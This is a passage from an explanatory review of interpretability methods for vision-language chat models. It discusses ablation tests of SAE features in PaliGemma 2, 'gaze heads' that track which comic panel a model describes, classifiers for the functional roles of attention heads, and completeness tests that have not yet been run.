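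The test is less informative about individual labels. Removing a PaliGemma 2 feature associated with "right side of" lowered accuracy by 30.6 points and had no effect on questions about non-spatial relations such as "wears" or "holds". To justify the label "right side of" rather than a broader one such as "spatial relation", removing the feature would also need to affect questions about the right more than questions about the left. The researchers label another feature "left of" in one table and "left/right of" in another.

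They also kept the question the same and replaced the picture with a plain grey image. Most of the features' activation didn't depend on the picture. On average, activation fell by only 8.3% for PaliGemma 2's spatial features, 21.8% for features linked to unsafe requests, and 36.8% for features linked to reading text. Batra and colleagues take these drops as confirmation that the features respond to images. But if spatial features keep more than 90% of their activation with a grey image, a label like "things facing each other" mostly describes something they get from the words. The average may include a constant amount that doesn't affect the answer, in which case the picture matters more than these percentages suggest.

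### Heads that look at what the model describes

Some attention heads have a clear role that no list of things in pictures could express. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They gave every head a score:

gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where Aₖₖ is the share of its attention that the head gives to panel k when the question is about panel k. A head that always looks at the first panel gets at most 1/6, and a head that ignores the picture gets 0. The researchers called the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads gaze heads. As the model described a strip without any question about a particular panel, these heads moved from panel to panel in step with the text.

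To test whether the heads control the description, the researchers forced the heads' attention onto one panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. The answer matched that panel 83.1% of the time, where guessing would give 16.7%. When they switched panels every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3" but described whichever panel the heads were attending to. In ordinary photographs, directing the heads to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads chosen at random.

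The table shows the best result for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Gaze heads | Random other heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7 | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7 | 31.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads develop only when the image encoder and language model are trained together, but they haven't tested this directly. LLaVA and Bunny weren't trained this way. A description that is true of one chat model may therefore be false of another with a similar design.

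"Attends to the region the model is describing" describes a function rather than a concept. The head might carry information about a cat on one panel and a treasure map on the next, so a list of texts for its output would probably look incoherent. But the description is precise enough to predict where the head will attend for a new picture and question, and what will happen if someone moves its attention. It covers only where the head attends, not which information it takes from there.

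Broader functions are harder to identify. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied eight, including recognising objects, recalling facts and mathematical reasoning. They broke 1,409 questions into steps, labelled each step with a function, and trained simple classifiers to predict the function from a head's output. For each function, they then suppressed the 10% of heads whose classifiers performed best. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on mathematical steps was zero when they suppressed the selected heads, compared with 65.9% when they suppressed random heads.

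A fall to zero might mean that the heads do mathematics, or that the model can't write a sensible answer without them. Suppressing heads selected for a different function did less damage, which supports the labels to some extent. But each classifier also received the average output of all heads in the same layer, so a head could get a good score because of the other heads. Jiang and colleagues also found that one head can serve several functions, so a single label may again be incomplete.

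### Which tests are still missing?

In the main test of completeness for CLIP, researchers replaced 64 heads with combinations of text vectors and measured how much accuracy remained. Nobody appears to have done this yet with a chat model's heads or image tokens. Chat models also have no equivalent of SpLiCE's weighted word lists. LatentLens and the verbalization lens list the best words for an image token, but they don't combine them into a replacement for it. Nobody seems to have compared texts with the same number of random vectors in chat models either, a comparison that gave some of the better evidence that CLIP's texts were meaningful.

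In CLIP, researchers chose which location heads to remove by reading the heads' text descriptions. In chat models, they chose components using firing rates, attention scores or classifiers, so those removals don't show whether someone could find the right component from its written label. Editing image tokens with the words "ant" and "iPod" comes closest to showing this, because the word determined the change.

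A replacement test on a chat model would need many questions about each picture, because an image token rebuilt from "dog" and "grass" might let the model name the animal but not say whether it is wearing a collar.
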